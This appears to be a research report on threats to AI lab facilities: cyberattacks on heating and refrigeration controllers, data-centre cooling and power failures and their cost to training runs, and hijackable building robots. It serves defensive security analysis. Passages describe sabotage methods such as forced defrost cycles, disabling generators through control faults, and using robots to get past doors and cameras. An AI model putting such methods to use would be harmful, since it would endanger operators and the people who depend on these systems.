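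Local media reported at the time that the disruption affected Sykhiv, a district of around 100,000 people. If they all lived in 600 buildings, each building would house about 170 people, which is plausible for large apartment blocks. The local reports therefore fit Dragos's number better, though they don't establish that the whole district lost heat. SecurityWeek's wording also leaves unclear whether 600 buildings lost heat or the facility serves 600 buildings. The SBU had a wartime reason to play down the damage, while Dragos sells protection against such attacks.

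The attribution to Russia is weaker than WIRED's headline suggests. Dragos did not blame any group or government. Russia is the obvious suspect because the attackers connected from internet addresses in Moscow, and Russia was at war with Ukraine and had attacked its infrastructure before. But the addresses alone don't show who was behind the connections.

WIRED called the 2024 Lviv attack the first confirmed case of hackers directly sabotaging a heating utility. Hackers had cut off heating on a smaller scale in Lappeenranta, Finland, in late 2016, when a flood of internet traffic hit the controllers of two apartment buildings. Valtia, which managed the buildings, said the controllers kept restarting and never ran long enough to heat them. The attackers didn't need to know anything about heating, and may not have known what the controllers were for.

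### The French supermarkets

Ice builds up on the cooling coils of commercial freezers, so the controller regularly warms the coils to melt it and then resumes cooling. On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers destroyed food by misusing this defrost function. They started continuous defrost cycles and set a target temperature of 50°C, according to the broadcaster BFMTV, as cited in Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026).

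CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, published the official account, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a notice that gives the findings of five security and intelligence bodies. It reports that about 700 retail sites were affected and that fires broke out in at least 15 cases. Most victims belonged to large chains such as Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, but they also included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The attackers also targeted controllers at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

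The first reports counted fewer stores. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cited BFMTV's figures of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The retailers noticed the attack quickly, and Coopérative U's chief executive, Dominique Schelcher, confirmed it publicly while refrigeration specialists were still trying to restore the equipment. Some stores still had to throw away all their perishable food.

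Estimates of the total loss differ by about a factor of ten. BFMTV estimated several million euros, while Vie publique's *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, a French government page from 13 November, puts food losses alone at several tens of millions. Spread over 700 sites, €5 million would be about €7,000 per site and €30 million about €43,000. *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reported losses of tens of thousands of euros at one store in Haguenau and more than €200,000 at another. These losses fit the higher estimate better, although reporters tend to hear about the worst cases first. The government's figure is also more recent, so it is probably closer to the truth.

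Early reports identified the equipment as older controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. By 14 October, at least two French supermarkets that used a different make, Dixell, had also had their food stocks disrupted, according to *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026).

Both manufacturers say a fix was already available to customers. In statements to the trade publication Cooling Post, Danfoss said it had told owners of affected controllers to update their software, and Copeland, which makes the Dixell products, said it had fixed potential flaws after a warning in November 2025. The warning came from "Clarity", presumably a misspelling of Claroty, the company that counted data-centre devices. If the attackers used these flaws, the supermarkets, like Google's Sydney office, had not installed a known fix. The manufacturers have an interest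 in this account, and CERT-FR's notice does not identify the flaws the attackers used.

The French case was an attack on refrigeration itself, unlike the Target breach, but the attackers seem to have wanted only to destroy the food. CERT-FR mentions no stolen data and no lateral movement from the refrigerators to the retailers' other systems.

### The case against Iran

On 9 November, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the supermarket attacks. He called them the first large-scale cyberattack aimed at sabotage on French territory, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). CERT-FR identifies the unit responsible as Shahid Kaveh, better known by one of its online aliases, CyberAv3ngers (also spelled CyberAveng3rs).

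The published evidence is circumstantial, and CERT-FR presents it as a set of indications that point in the same direction. The attackers surveyed other industrial equipment from the same infrastructure during the same period, using methods the unit had used since at least April. They used the unit's usual search tool and left traces of Farsi. A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicized the attack on 13 October. The Paris prosecutor added that investigators had found internet addresses leading to devices in Iran.

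Someone else could have planted the Farsi, and an outlet can publicize an attack that its own side didn't carry out. The shared infrastructure is stronger evidence. The unit had also claimed a campaign in March and April 2026 against industrial equipment that included refrigeration in Israel. Together, this evidence makes a good case, and the French agencies presumably know more than they published. France has rarely blamed a particular country for a cyberattack (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*), so officials were probably confident.

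Poireault reported that the prosecutor had linked the supermarket attacks to two Iranian units, Shahid Kaveh and Shahid Shoostari. But CERT-FR attributes the attacks to Shahid Kaveh alone, and blames Shahid Shoostari for earlier operations, including one against the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

The French prosecutor's office has concluded that the attackers were serving Iran, and French authorities have requested international arrest warrants, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. No court has tested the evidence. The French government is asking its European partners for sanctions, including entry bans and asset freezes.

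### November: more supermarkets and a blood service

On 2 November 2026, similar attacks hit grocery stores in at least nine other European countries. This time the compromised controllers were made by Copeland, whose controllers had already caused trouble in at least two French stores. The controllers' owners had had nearly three weeks since the first reports to disconnect or update them.

The same day, someone attacked a company that supplied refrigeration to the French blood service, the Établissement français du sang (EFS). EFS (2026) confirmed that the attack affected the systems that monitor and control cold rooms at three of its sites. Boero (2026), in *Comment des alarmes ont sauvé le plasma de l’EFS d’une cyberattaque*, identifies the supplier as Coolworld and reports that alarms during the night prevented any loss of plasma.

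The newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* reported that the attackers had changed the setting of cold rooms from −30°C to 110°C. Imperatrice (2026), in *Après les supermarchés, une cyberattaque menace les réserves de plasma*, makes clear that the rooms did not necessarily get that hot. A technician noticed in time, and the authorities reported no consequences for patients. Some later articles nevertheless described the rooms as having reached boiling temperature. A cold room's equipment may be unable to produce the temperature set on its controller, but even a modest rise can ruin plasma.

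Officials have been more cautious about these incidents than about the October attacks. Barrot directly mentioned only the French supermarkets, and France's attribution to Iran does not cover the blood service, according to Poireault. The similar methods and timing suggest a connection, but the French attacks had been in the news for three weeks by November, so other hackers could have copied them.

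On 5 November, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies published a fact sheet on refrigeration. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, quotes its warning that attackers may "force units into continuous heating and defrost cycles", with loss of stock and hazards from the equipment itself. The agencies advised owners to:

- take controllers off the open internet, and put any remote access that they still need behind a firewall
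- separate OT from business networks
- change default passwords and require stronger proof of identity at login
- let only approved devices change settings
- replace equipment that its maker no longer supports
- keep backups offline and test them

The agencies singled out health care, chemicals, food and transport as sectors that rely heavily on remotely monitored refrigeration. Coker's examples do not include data centres, but most of the advice is not specific to refrigerators and would apply equally to chiller controllers.

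Owners and suppliers responded quickly by the standards of building controls, where flaws often go unrepaired for years. Censys found that the number of units of the two affected products visible on the internet had fallen by 53% by the day of the fact sheet, but nearly half were still visible after two waves of attacks.

### Getting in

McGraw needed his job as a guard to reach the locked room. The attackers in Lviv and France apparently did not have to visit the places they damaged, and the blood service's attackers went through a supplier's systems. Physical security would have made no difference to the remote attacks.

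The skill involved is harder to compare. McGraw used tools he had downloaded. CyberScoop called FrostyGoop "simple" in its headline, *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*, but its users had to stay in a company's network for months and learn which values to change. The French attack required less knowledge of each victim, because hundreds of stores had similar controllers and one method could work on many of them. Its scale and the official attribution to a military unit make it sound more sophisticated than it may have been, since a state can use simple methods when they are enough.

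This suggests that attackers much less capable than those an AI lab must worry about most for theft could sabotage its cooling, at least where the controls are exposed or poorly separated from other networks.

### Noticing in time

Intruders can go unnoticed both before and after they change anything. The table includes a German office building where, in 2021, intruders erased the settings of about three quarters of the automation devices and locked the devices with a key the owner didn't have. Limes Security, a company that helped recover the key, described the case publicly without naming the building.

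| Incident | Before the effect | After the effect | What staff could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas, 2009 | More than four months of access | No reported change in temperature | Repair the computers after the arrest |
| Lviv, 2024 | Up to nine months of access | Almost two days to restore heating | Not reported |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Not reported | Noticed within hours, too late for some stock | Call refrigeration specialists; discard spoiled food |
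| French blood service, 2026 | Not reported | Alarms the same night | Intervene before any plasma was lost |
| German office building, 2021 | Not reported | Obvious once the controls failed | Switch lights at the circuit breakers |

The German staff's manual fallback was clumsy but worked, because a light with power stays on without a computer. Heating and refrigeration are harder to run by hand, because someone has to be there, know which equipment to override, and act before the temperature has moved too far.

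The attackers struck the supermarkets when most of the staff were at home. An unopened freezer that loses power stays cold for some time, but these freezers were heating their contents, which left much less time to respond. Servers produce their own heat, so an operator would have even less time.

The blood service suffered the same kind of attack and lost nothing, apparently because its alarms worked and a technician responded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the supermarkets, because closer monitoring is easier to justify at three sites that store plasma than at 700 shops, and the supermarkets may have had alarms that nobody was there to answer. An alarm is only useful if attackers can't switch it off or feed it false readings, as they did to the controllers in Lviv. A separate thermometer with its own connection to the person on call would still show that the room was warming.

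## What losing cooling or power does to a data centre

There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers stopping a data centre through its cooling or power controls, so accidents are the best evidence of what such sabotage could do. In recent years, failures of cooling or power equipment have halted a derivatives exchange, cut off a bank and an airline from their cloud services, and disabled hundreds of South Korean government systems. Most of these accidents interrupted service for hours or days and destroyed little, though the South Korean one was a fire that did extensive damage.

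### CyrusOne, near Chicago, 2025

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. It sold the building to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and leased space back for 15 years, so it depends on a landlord for cooling, as many AI labs do.

CyrusOne said that in late November 2025, staff and contractors at the site failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system (quoted in Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

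The trouble developed slowly. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). At 8:41 that evening, more than 16 hours later, CME announced that it had halted trading. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) cites unnamed people who said the temperature inside passed 38°C, but nobody has published how quickly it rose. Trading stopped for more than ten hours, and CME had restored all its services by the end of the next day. The building never lost power, and neither company reported any destroyed hardware.

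CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. Tenants usually have to rely on the landlord for such forecasts, and a backup site is of little use if the forecast is wrong. Some leases let a tenant leave after repeated cooling failures.

### Microsoft, Sydney, 2023

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centres in Sydney. The voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, and the chillers in several buildings shut down. DCD's *Staffing levels*, which quotes Microsoft's final review, describes what followed.

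Some chillers restarted automatically, but 13 did not, so technicians had to go up to the roofs and restart them one at a time. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the pipes was hot enough to damage the chillers, so a built-in protection kept them from starting. Those five served two data halls, which had seven chillers in total and needed at least four.

As the halls warmed, some equipment began to shut itself down. At 11:34, just under three hours after the voltage dip, staff began switching off the rest remotely. The water then cooled enough for the chillers to restart at 12:12, and the halls were back at a normal temperature by 13:30, less than five hours after the dip. Most services had recovered by 22:40, but repairs took more than four days, and the last services did not recover until 3 September.

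The heat also damaged some storage hardware, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, which summarizes Microsoft's preliminary review. Staff removed and refitted components by hand to find the ones that kept machines from starting, and replaced several. Some customers, including the Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, lost service completely because every copy of their data was offline at once.

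The preliminary review gave the size of the night team, three people, as part of the cause. Microsoft later explained that it had counted only the staff available to restart chillers, and that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the heaviest load. It changed the order in which chillers are restarted and updated the software that should have made the trip to the roof unnecessary.

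### Microsoft, western United States, 2026

Cooling failures leave some time to react, but power failures may leave only minutes. At 07:54 UTC on 7 February 2026, a transformer failed at one of Microsoft's data centres in its West US region. The generators started, but a fault in a control system kept the load from transferring to them automatically, so the servers ran on batteries until the batteries were drained. Customers began losing service at 07:58.

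According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), staff had generator power running to 90% of the server racks by 09:31 and to all of them by 11:29. Two groups of storage machines failed to start properly and needed manual work, which delayed the computers that depended on them. The last services recovered at 04:24 the next day, more than 20 hours after the first failures. Microsoft doesn't report any destroyed hardware.

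This accident resembles an attack on a building's controls more than the others do, because a control fault made working generators useless for over an hour. An intruder who could cause the same fault could disable the generators without damaging them, although Microsoft's account doesn't suggest that an outsider could have reached this control system.

### Daejeon, South Korea, 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon. Contractors were moving ageing backup batteries away from the servers as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). The institute says the first failure was in the basement, while other reports say it was in the server room. The fire burned for almost 22 hours (ESS News' *South Korea hit by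 ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*).

A data centre fire in South Korea destroyed 96 government systems. Staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Most of the interruption was therefore deliberate. Most of the destroyed systems had backups of their data, but G-Drive, an online store for officials' files that held 858 terabytes, had none.

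Having a copy of the data didn't make recovery quick. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that only 4.3% of the centre's systems had a separate server ready to take over. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that 450 of 709 affected services were working again nearly four weeks after the fire. Its opening line describes this as recovering over 60% of the lost data, but the figures are for services.

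| Accident | From first fault or warning to loss of service | Time to restore services | Permanent losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyrusOne, 2025 | More than 16 hours | By the end of the next day | None reported |
| Microsoft, Sydney, 2023 | Under 3 hours | 14 hours for most, over 4 days for all | Some storage components |
| Microsoft, West US, 2026 | About 4 minutes | More than 20 hours | None reported |
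| Daejeon, 2025 | Not reported | 63% of services after nearly 4 weeks | 96 systems; 858 terabytes without a backup |

### What limits the damage

Automatic shutdown is probably the most important protection for the hardware. Servers produce nearly all the heat in a data hall, so switching them off removes the main source of heat. In Sydney, this also cooled the water enough for the chillers to restart. But shutdown still interrupts the service, which is enough for a saboteur who only wants to disrupt a lab's work. Someone who wanted to destroy the servers would also have to stop them from shutting down. This should be harder if the servers respond to their own temperature sensors, which false readings in the BMS would not affect.

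Spare cooling works well when one machine breaks, but much less well when the same event hits all of them. The voltage dip in Sydney did this, even though the two halls had two more chillers than they were using. An attack on the controls could have the same effect. Claroty warns that operators may trust spare equipment too much, because it can have the same flaws as the equipment it replaces. This seems right, because if a site has seven identical chillers, any flaw in the software of one is in all of them.

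Staff recovered the Sydney and West US sites using manual control, but slowly. This requires enough people on site who know which machine to restart first. The CyrusOne outage shows that people under pressure can also make a failure worse.

AI clusters may allow less time to respond than the halls in Sydney did. Liquid-cooled systems handle much greater heat loads and tend to have less capacity to absorb heat when cooling stops, according to the engineering consultancy Cundall (*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*). The three hours before the forced shutdown in Sydney are therefore a poor guide to how long a dense training cluster could run without chillers.

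### What an interruption costs a training run

While training a model, a lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. After an interruption, the run resumes from the last checkpoint, so the lab loses only the work done since then.

Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe a particular lab. If the power fails at a random moment, the last checkpoint will be half an hour old on average. The lost work is

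100,000 chips × 0.5 hours = 50,000 chip-hours,

or 100,000 chip-hours in the worst case. But the chips also stand idle until the site recovers. In the West US outage, Microsoft needed about 15.5 hours to restore the last of its computers. If the whole cluster waited that long, the idle time would be

100,000 chips × 15.5 hours = 1,550,000 chip-hours.

The total is 1.6 million chip-hours, 97% of which is idle time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the outage would cost $3.2 million and delay the run by 16 hours, or 0.7% of its planned length. Saving checkpoints every four hours would raise the average lost work to 200,000 chip-hours, which is still small compared with the idle time. A lab could therefore reduce the cost of an outage mainly by restarting faster.

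Bloomberg Government's statement that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training looks exaggerated for a single outage of this kind. It could be right in two situations, the first of which is repeated outages. An intruder who could cause the same outage every week would take away nearly a tenth of the lab's computing time, and the staff might spend much longer looking for the cause.

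The lab could also lose its checkpoints. If a fire like the one in Daejeon destroyed every copy 60 days into the run, the lab would lose 144 million chip-hours, 90 times as much as in the ordinary outage. Keeping a copy in another building prevents this, but a checkpoint contains the model's weights, so the lab has to protect each extra copy from theft.

### The Killnet claim

In April 2026, the threat intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked STOR, a French data centre, and Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power systems. The attackers claimed access to 120,000 uninterruptible power supplies on 6,000 networks. Vecert also said they had stolen energy and monitoring data.

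Claroty repeats this as its main example of an attack on data centres and calls it a significant breach. It cites no confirmation from STOR, Alpha Technologies or any government, and neither company appears to have confirmed the claim publicly. Its evidence is Vecert's report and the attackers' pictures of control screens, which Claroty captions as showing "alleged control". Nobody has reported that any of the devices cut power.

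The number Killnet claimed is also hard to interpret. It is more than seven times the 16,057 uninterruptible power supplies in Claroty's sample of data-centre devices, so if the number is real, most of the devices are probably in other kinds of buildings. Seeing a device on a monitoring screen doesn't prove that someone can switch it off.

The Killnet name adds little credibility to the 2026 claim, because whoever made it may have had little in common with the earlier hackers. The group disappeared from public view in late 2023 after Russian media identified its founder. According to The Record, a new owner then reportedly bought its assets for between $10,000 and $50,000, and the original administrators left.

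Part of the claim is plausible, because attackers have reached uninterruptible power supplies before. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptable Power Supply Devices* (2022), an alert issued with the US Department of Energy, warned that intruders were getting into internet-connected units, often through unchanged default passwords. The alert doesn't mention any data centre losing power as a result.

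### Has a cyberattack ever stopped a data centre this way?

The closest precedent is from Ukraine. According to the National Academies white paper, Russian government hackers attacked the backup power of a communications centre in 2015 before attacking the electricity grid, to block communications after the grid attack. But the paper doesn't describe the centre as a data centre.

The same paper mentions a hacker shutting down a data centre's cooling and destroying many computers. It gives no place, date or victim, and cites only earlier work by its author, the control-systems consultant Joe Weiss. Weiss also keeps a private database of more than 17 million "control system cyber incidents", some of which damaged data centres. That term covers accidents as well as attacks, so even if every entry is accurate, the database doesn't establish that an attack has damaged a data centre.

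Two weeks after the Sydney outage, Weiss suggested in Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023) that it might have been malicious. He argued that five chillers were extremely unlikely to miss their restart signals by chance during a voltage dip that backup power had failed to absorb. That argument is strong only if the failures were independent, but the same dip hit all the chillers and their shared restart process then failed. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told DCD that he had been involved in a similar incident, in which the water also became too hot for the chillers to start. Microsoft's explanation is much more likely than an attack.

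Weiss's warning that sabotage can pass for a malfunction is better supported. He describes a Saudi petrochemical plant that shut down in June 2017. The manufacturer examined the safety controllers and found nothing wrong, because the malware was on an engineer's workstation. The plant restarted with the malware still in place, and investigators found it only after another shutdown in August. Investigations can be slow even when people suspect an attack. CERT Polska took more than three months to complete *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, its analysis of an attack on a Polish plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people.

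An attack on a data centre could therefore have gone unrecognized, but there is no good evidence that one has. Some attacks on data centres in the Russia-Ukraine war have used physical weapons. A drone strike hit a Yandex data centre in Vladimir, Russia (DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*), and Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026 disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

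## Robots in buildings

Unlike chillers, cameras and door controllers, a robot on the same network can move around the building, and some robots can open doors. The clearest public case of real misuse was in May 2024, when strangers took over home vacuum robots in at least three US cities and used them to watch and insult the owners. Most other evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, and there is no published case from a data centre or an AI lab.

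### How a robot differs from a camera

Agility Robotics supplies humanoid robots to warehouses and factories. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, a talk by two of its engineers (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), describes a robot as a small computer on unreliable Wi-Fi that sends data to a cloud service and is controlled from there. It adds, "Only difference: It can move." The software that assigns work to Agility's robots runs in Amazon's cloud, according to the engineers' summary of the talk. Customers therefore depend on the maker's security, as Verkada's customers did when one support account could open everyone's cameras. Agility says its precautions include a separate identity for each device, which the company can revoke, and temporary, logged access for staff.

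The owner of a fixed camera controls its view by choosing where to mount it, but this offers less protection if a robot with its own camera can enter the room. The G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, has cameras, two microphones and a laser scanner for mapping its surroundings. A robot that navigates on its own usually needs such a map, so an intruder who gains access to the robot may also find something close to a floor plan.

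According to Cynerio (2022), a company that sells security for hospital equipment, Aethon's TUG delivery robots open doors and take elevators without help. Whoever controls such a robot has some of the access that an employee's badge gives.

### Where data centres and AI companies use robots

Patrol and inspection are the best-known uses. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, reported a "huge, huge uptick in interest" from data centres over the previous year, according to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece...* (Angelo, 2026). Spot costs between $175,000 and $300,000, and the company estimates that it pays for itself within two years. Customers want it to guard the perimeter, find leaks, map sites and monitor construction. The claims about demand come from the manufacturer, and Angelo doesn't say how many robots are in use or name a data centre that uses them.

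Robots that handle equipment are mostly still on trial. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's interviews with current and former workers, reports that Meta has been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that restarts servers, and machines from ABB that remove and refit components at its Prometheus site in Ohio. The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Simpler robots that move server racks and track inventory are already in use at several sites, though the inventory robots can have trouble at corners and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one.

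Other companies are at earlier stages. Microsoft has built a research system in which one robot arm moves cables aside and another plugs in a transceiver, the part that connects a cable to a machine. Google expressed interest in robots for handling racks of AI chips, which are much heavier than ordinary racks, according to Data Center Frontier's *OCP 2024 Spotlight* (2024). Hyperscale Data, a US company, plans to put humanoid robots in its data centre in Michigan. Its subsidiary was due to start making the first 30 in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026).

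AI companies also buy robots to study what their models can do with them. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks it completed as the team without it. The experiment took place in a warehouse, according to Ilie, Freeman and Troy's account of the follow-up work. In May 2026, Meta bought a start-up that develops AI models for robots and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech*, 2026). Neither company's research shows that robots move freely around the offices where staff develop frontier models.

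### The hijacked vacuum cleaners

On 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson of Minnesota heard broken-up sounds from his robot vacuum, a Deebot X2 made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. Its app showed that a stranger was watching through the camera and using the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it began moving again almost immediately, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. The same day, someone used another X2 to chase its owner's dog in Los Angeles, and five days later a voice from a third robot shouted slurs at its owner in El Paso. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (ABC News, Australia, 2024) says it is unclear how many robots the hackers took over.

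The details come from the victims, but Ecovacs confirmed to Swenson that an unauthorized person had obtained his account and password. The company thought the intruder had probably used a password stolen from another website, and said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

That explanation is probably incomplete. A four-digit PIN should have protected the camera and the steering even from someone who had the password. In December 2023, after warning Ecovacs, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown that an attacker could bypass the PIN. Swenson had also changed his password before the second intrusion, though the stranger may still have been logged in from the first.

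Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN flaw, but Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient. The company also promised a security upgrade for the X2 in November 2024. In August, nearly three months after the hijackings, it had responded to the researchers' wider findings with a statement, quoted by PC Gamer, that users "do not need to worry excessively".

Swenson was glad that the hackers had been so loud, because they could have watched his family without his knowing. ABC's reporters had silently taken photographs through the camera of another Ecovacs robot, with its owner's consent and without entering the building, according to the article reproduced in *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Loosley, 2024). The researchers had also found that an intruder could switch off the sound meant to warn people when someone was using the camera.

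Recordings can also leave a building without any hacking. Ecovacs collects photos, videos and voice recordings from inside customers' homes to train its AI models, according to an ABC report quoted in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company describes the customers as "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme. A lab that bought such a robot for its offices would need to check what its staff agreed to when setting it up.

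### Hospital robots that open doors

In April 2022, Cynerio announced five flaws in the system that runs Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. One was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. HIPAA Journal reports that the flaws took little skill to exploit. An attacker could have gained full control of the robots' functions, stopped them from working or obtained sensitive information, according to the government advisory summarized in *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022).

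The flaws were in the server that controls and communicates with the robots, so an attacker would not have had to take over each robot separately. According to a US health department alert based on CISA's advisory, the flaws affected every version of the server software before version 24, and Aethon had put a mitigation plan in place. There appears to be no public report of anyone using the flaws against a hospital.

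HIPAA Journal also warns that hijacked robots could be used to attack hospital networks. That is plausible where the robots' server shares a network with other systems, but the researchers are not reported to have done it. Control of the robots themselves is better established, and it could be dangerous in a hospital even if the attack went no further.

### Unitree's walking robots

Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Unitree's robots. The first prominent case was an apparent backdoor in the Go1 robot dog that let outsiders watch customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Andreas Makris, who had found it with a colleague, then worked with Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov on a flaw in newer models that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control. They warned that one infected robot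 could infect others nearby.

| Made public | Robots | Found by | What it allowed | State of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | Go1 | Makris and a colleague | Watching customers remotely | Owners advised to disable the component |
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Makris, Finisterre and Severov | Complete control from nearby | Promised, but updates had not fixed it by 7 October |
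| December 2025 | G1 | Speakers at a German hacker congress | Control of any G1 on the internet | Unclear |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Olivier Laflamme | Complete control, by two routes | No confirmed fix for the robot's own software |

If the speakers' claim in the CCC programme is right, the December finding means an attacker no longer needs to be near the robot. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that Unitree has since patched a gap in its cloud service, possibly the one found in December. It is not known whether Laflamme's two flaws affect other models.

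None of these accounts describes an attack by a criminal or a spy. In the most dramatic hijacking of a Unitree robot, a demonstration staged for a reporter, a researcher at the security company Darknavy took control of a humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at the reporter, swinging its fist (Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*).

Unitree was slow to respond to the flaw made public in September 2025. According to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the finders first contacted the company on 14 May, and on 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years. Nine days after the finders published, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). But the updates available on 7 October did not fix this flaw.

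Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Few independent researchers can afford a $175,000 Spot to take apart. The long list of flaws found in Unitree's robots therefore doesn't show that other robots are safer. The robots that reporters have identified at data centres come from other makers, so the Unitree findings are weak evidence about whether those machines are secure.

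### What the G1 sent to China

The claim that the G1 spies on its owners is more disputed. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the robot a "trojan horse" because it sent data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the operator. The reports they decoded contained battery readings, joint temperatures, the robot's orientation and a list of running services. They did not confirm that it sent sound or pictures, although it could stream both.

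The paper's own numbers leave room for doubt in both directions. Each decoded report was about 4.6 kilobytes. But the paper also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, and at that rate the robot would send

1.03 megabits per second × 300 seconds ≈ 309 megabits, or about 39 megabytes,

between one report and the next. That is more than 8,000 times the size of a report, and enough for low-quality video. The figure may be a brief peak, or there may have been traffic that the researchers did not decode. They observed the robot for only ten minutes, and the paper does not explain the difference.

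The paper gives weaker evidence that robots can be used to get into other systems. The researchers ran their company's AI hacking tool on the G1, where it surveyed the manufacturer's servers and prepared attacks that they chose not to carry out. They also describe the robot as capable of lateral movement "within air-gapped facilities", but they don't test this in either of their two case studies. A robot with a radio standing beside an air-gapped computer could reach it only if the computer accepted a connection or the robot could use its hands to plug something into a socket.

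Some participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it. The paper recommends AI-powered defences of the kind Alias Robotics develops. The chairman of Agility Robotics, which competes with Chinese makers of humanoids, cited the findings to a US Senate subcommittee (Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate*). However, the paper rates the G1's security well above the industry average, which would be unlikely in a campaign against Unitree. That rating is doubtful, because it credits the robot with a safeguard that the paper's other findings show it lacks.

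### What a robot adds for an intruder

An intruder who already controls a building's cameras would gain most from a robot in the places those cameras don't cover. A patrol robot could pass close to desks, screens and equipment labels that a corridor camera shows only from a distance. If the intruder only watched while the robot followed its normal route, staff would have little to notice. Steering it elsewhere would reveal more but be conspicuous, at least while people were around.

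A robot's permission to open doors is useful to an intruder who controls the robot but not the door system, since the system would treat each opening as legitimate. It adds nothing for an intruder who already controls the doors. An open door is of limited use to a remote intruder. They could send the robot in to look around the room, but a robot without an arm could do little else there.

Robots that handle hardware could change this, because they can do things that otherwise require a person in the room. However, a saboteur could stop a whole hall through the cooling controls, whereas a robot arm would have to restart servers one by one while someone might be watching. The arm would be more useful for damaging or disconnecting particular machines, if it could find them. Meta's trials suggest that this is still difficult even for the robots' owners. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics,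 told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. Isolation would keep a hijacked robot from reaching a lab's other computers, which is also why Okta kept its cameras on a separate network. The robot could still see whatever is in front of it, so the lab would still have to decide which rooms it may enter.

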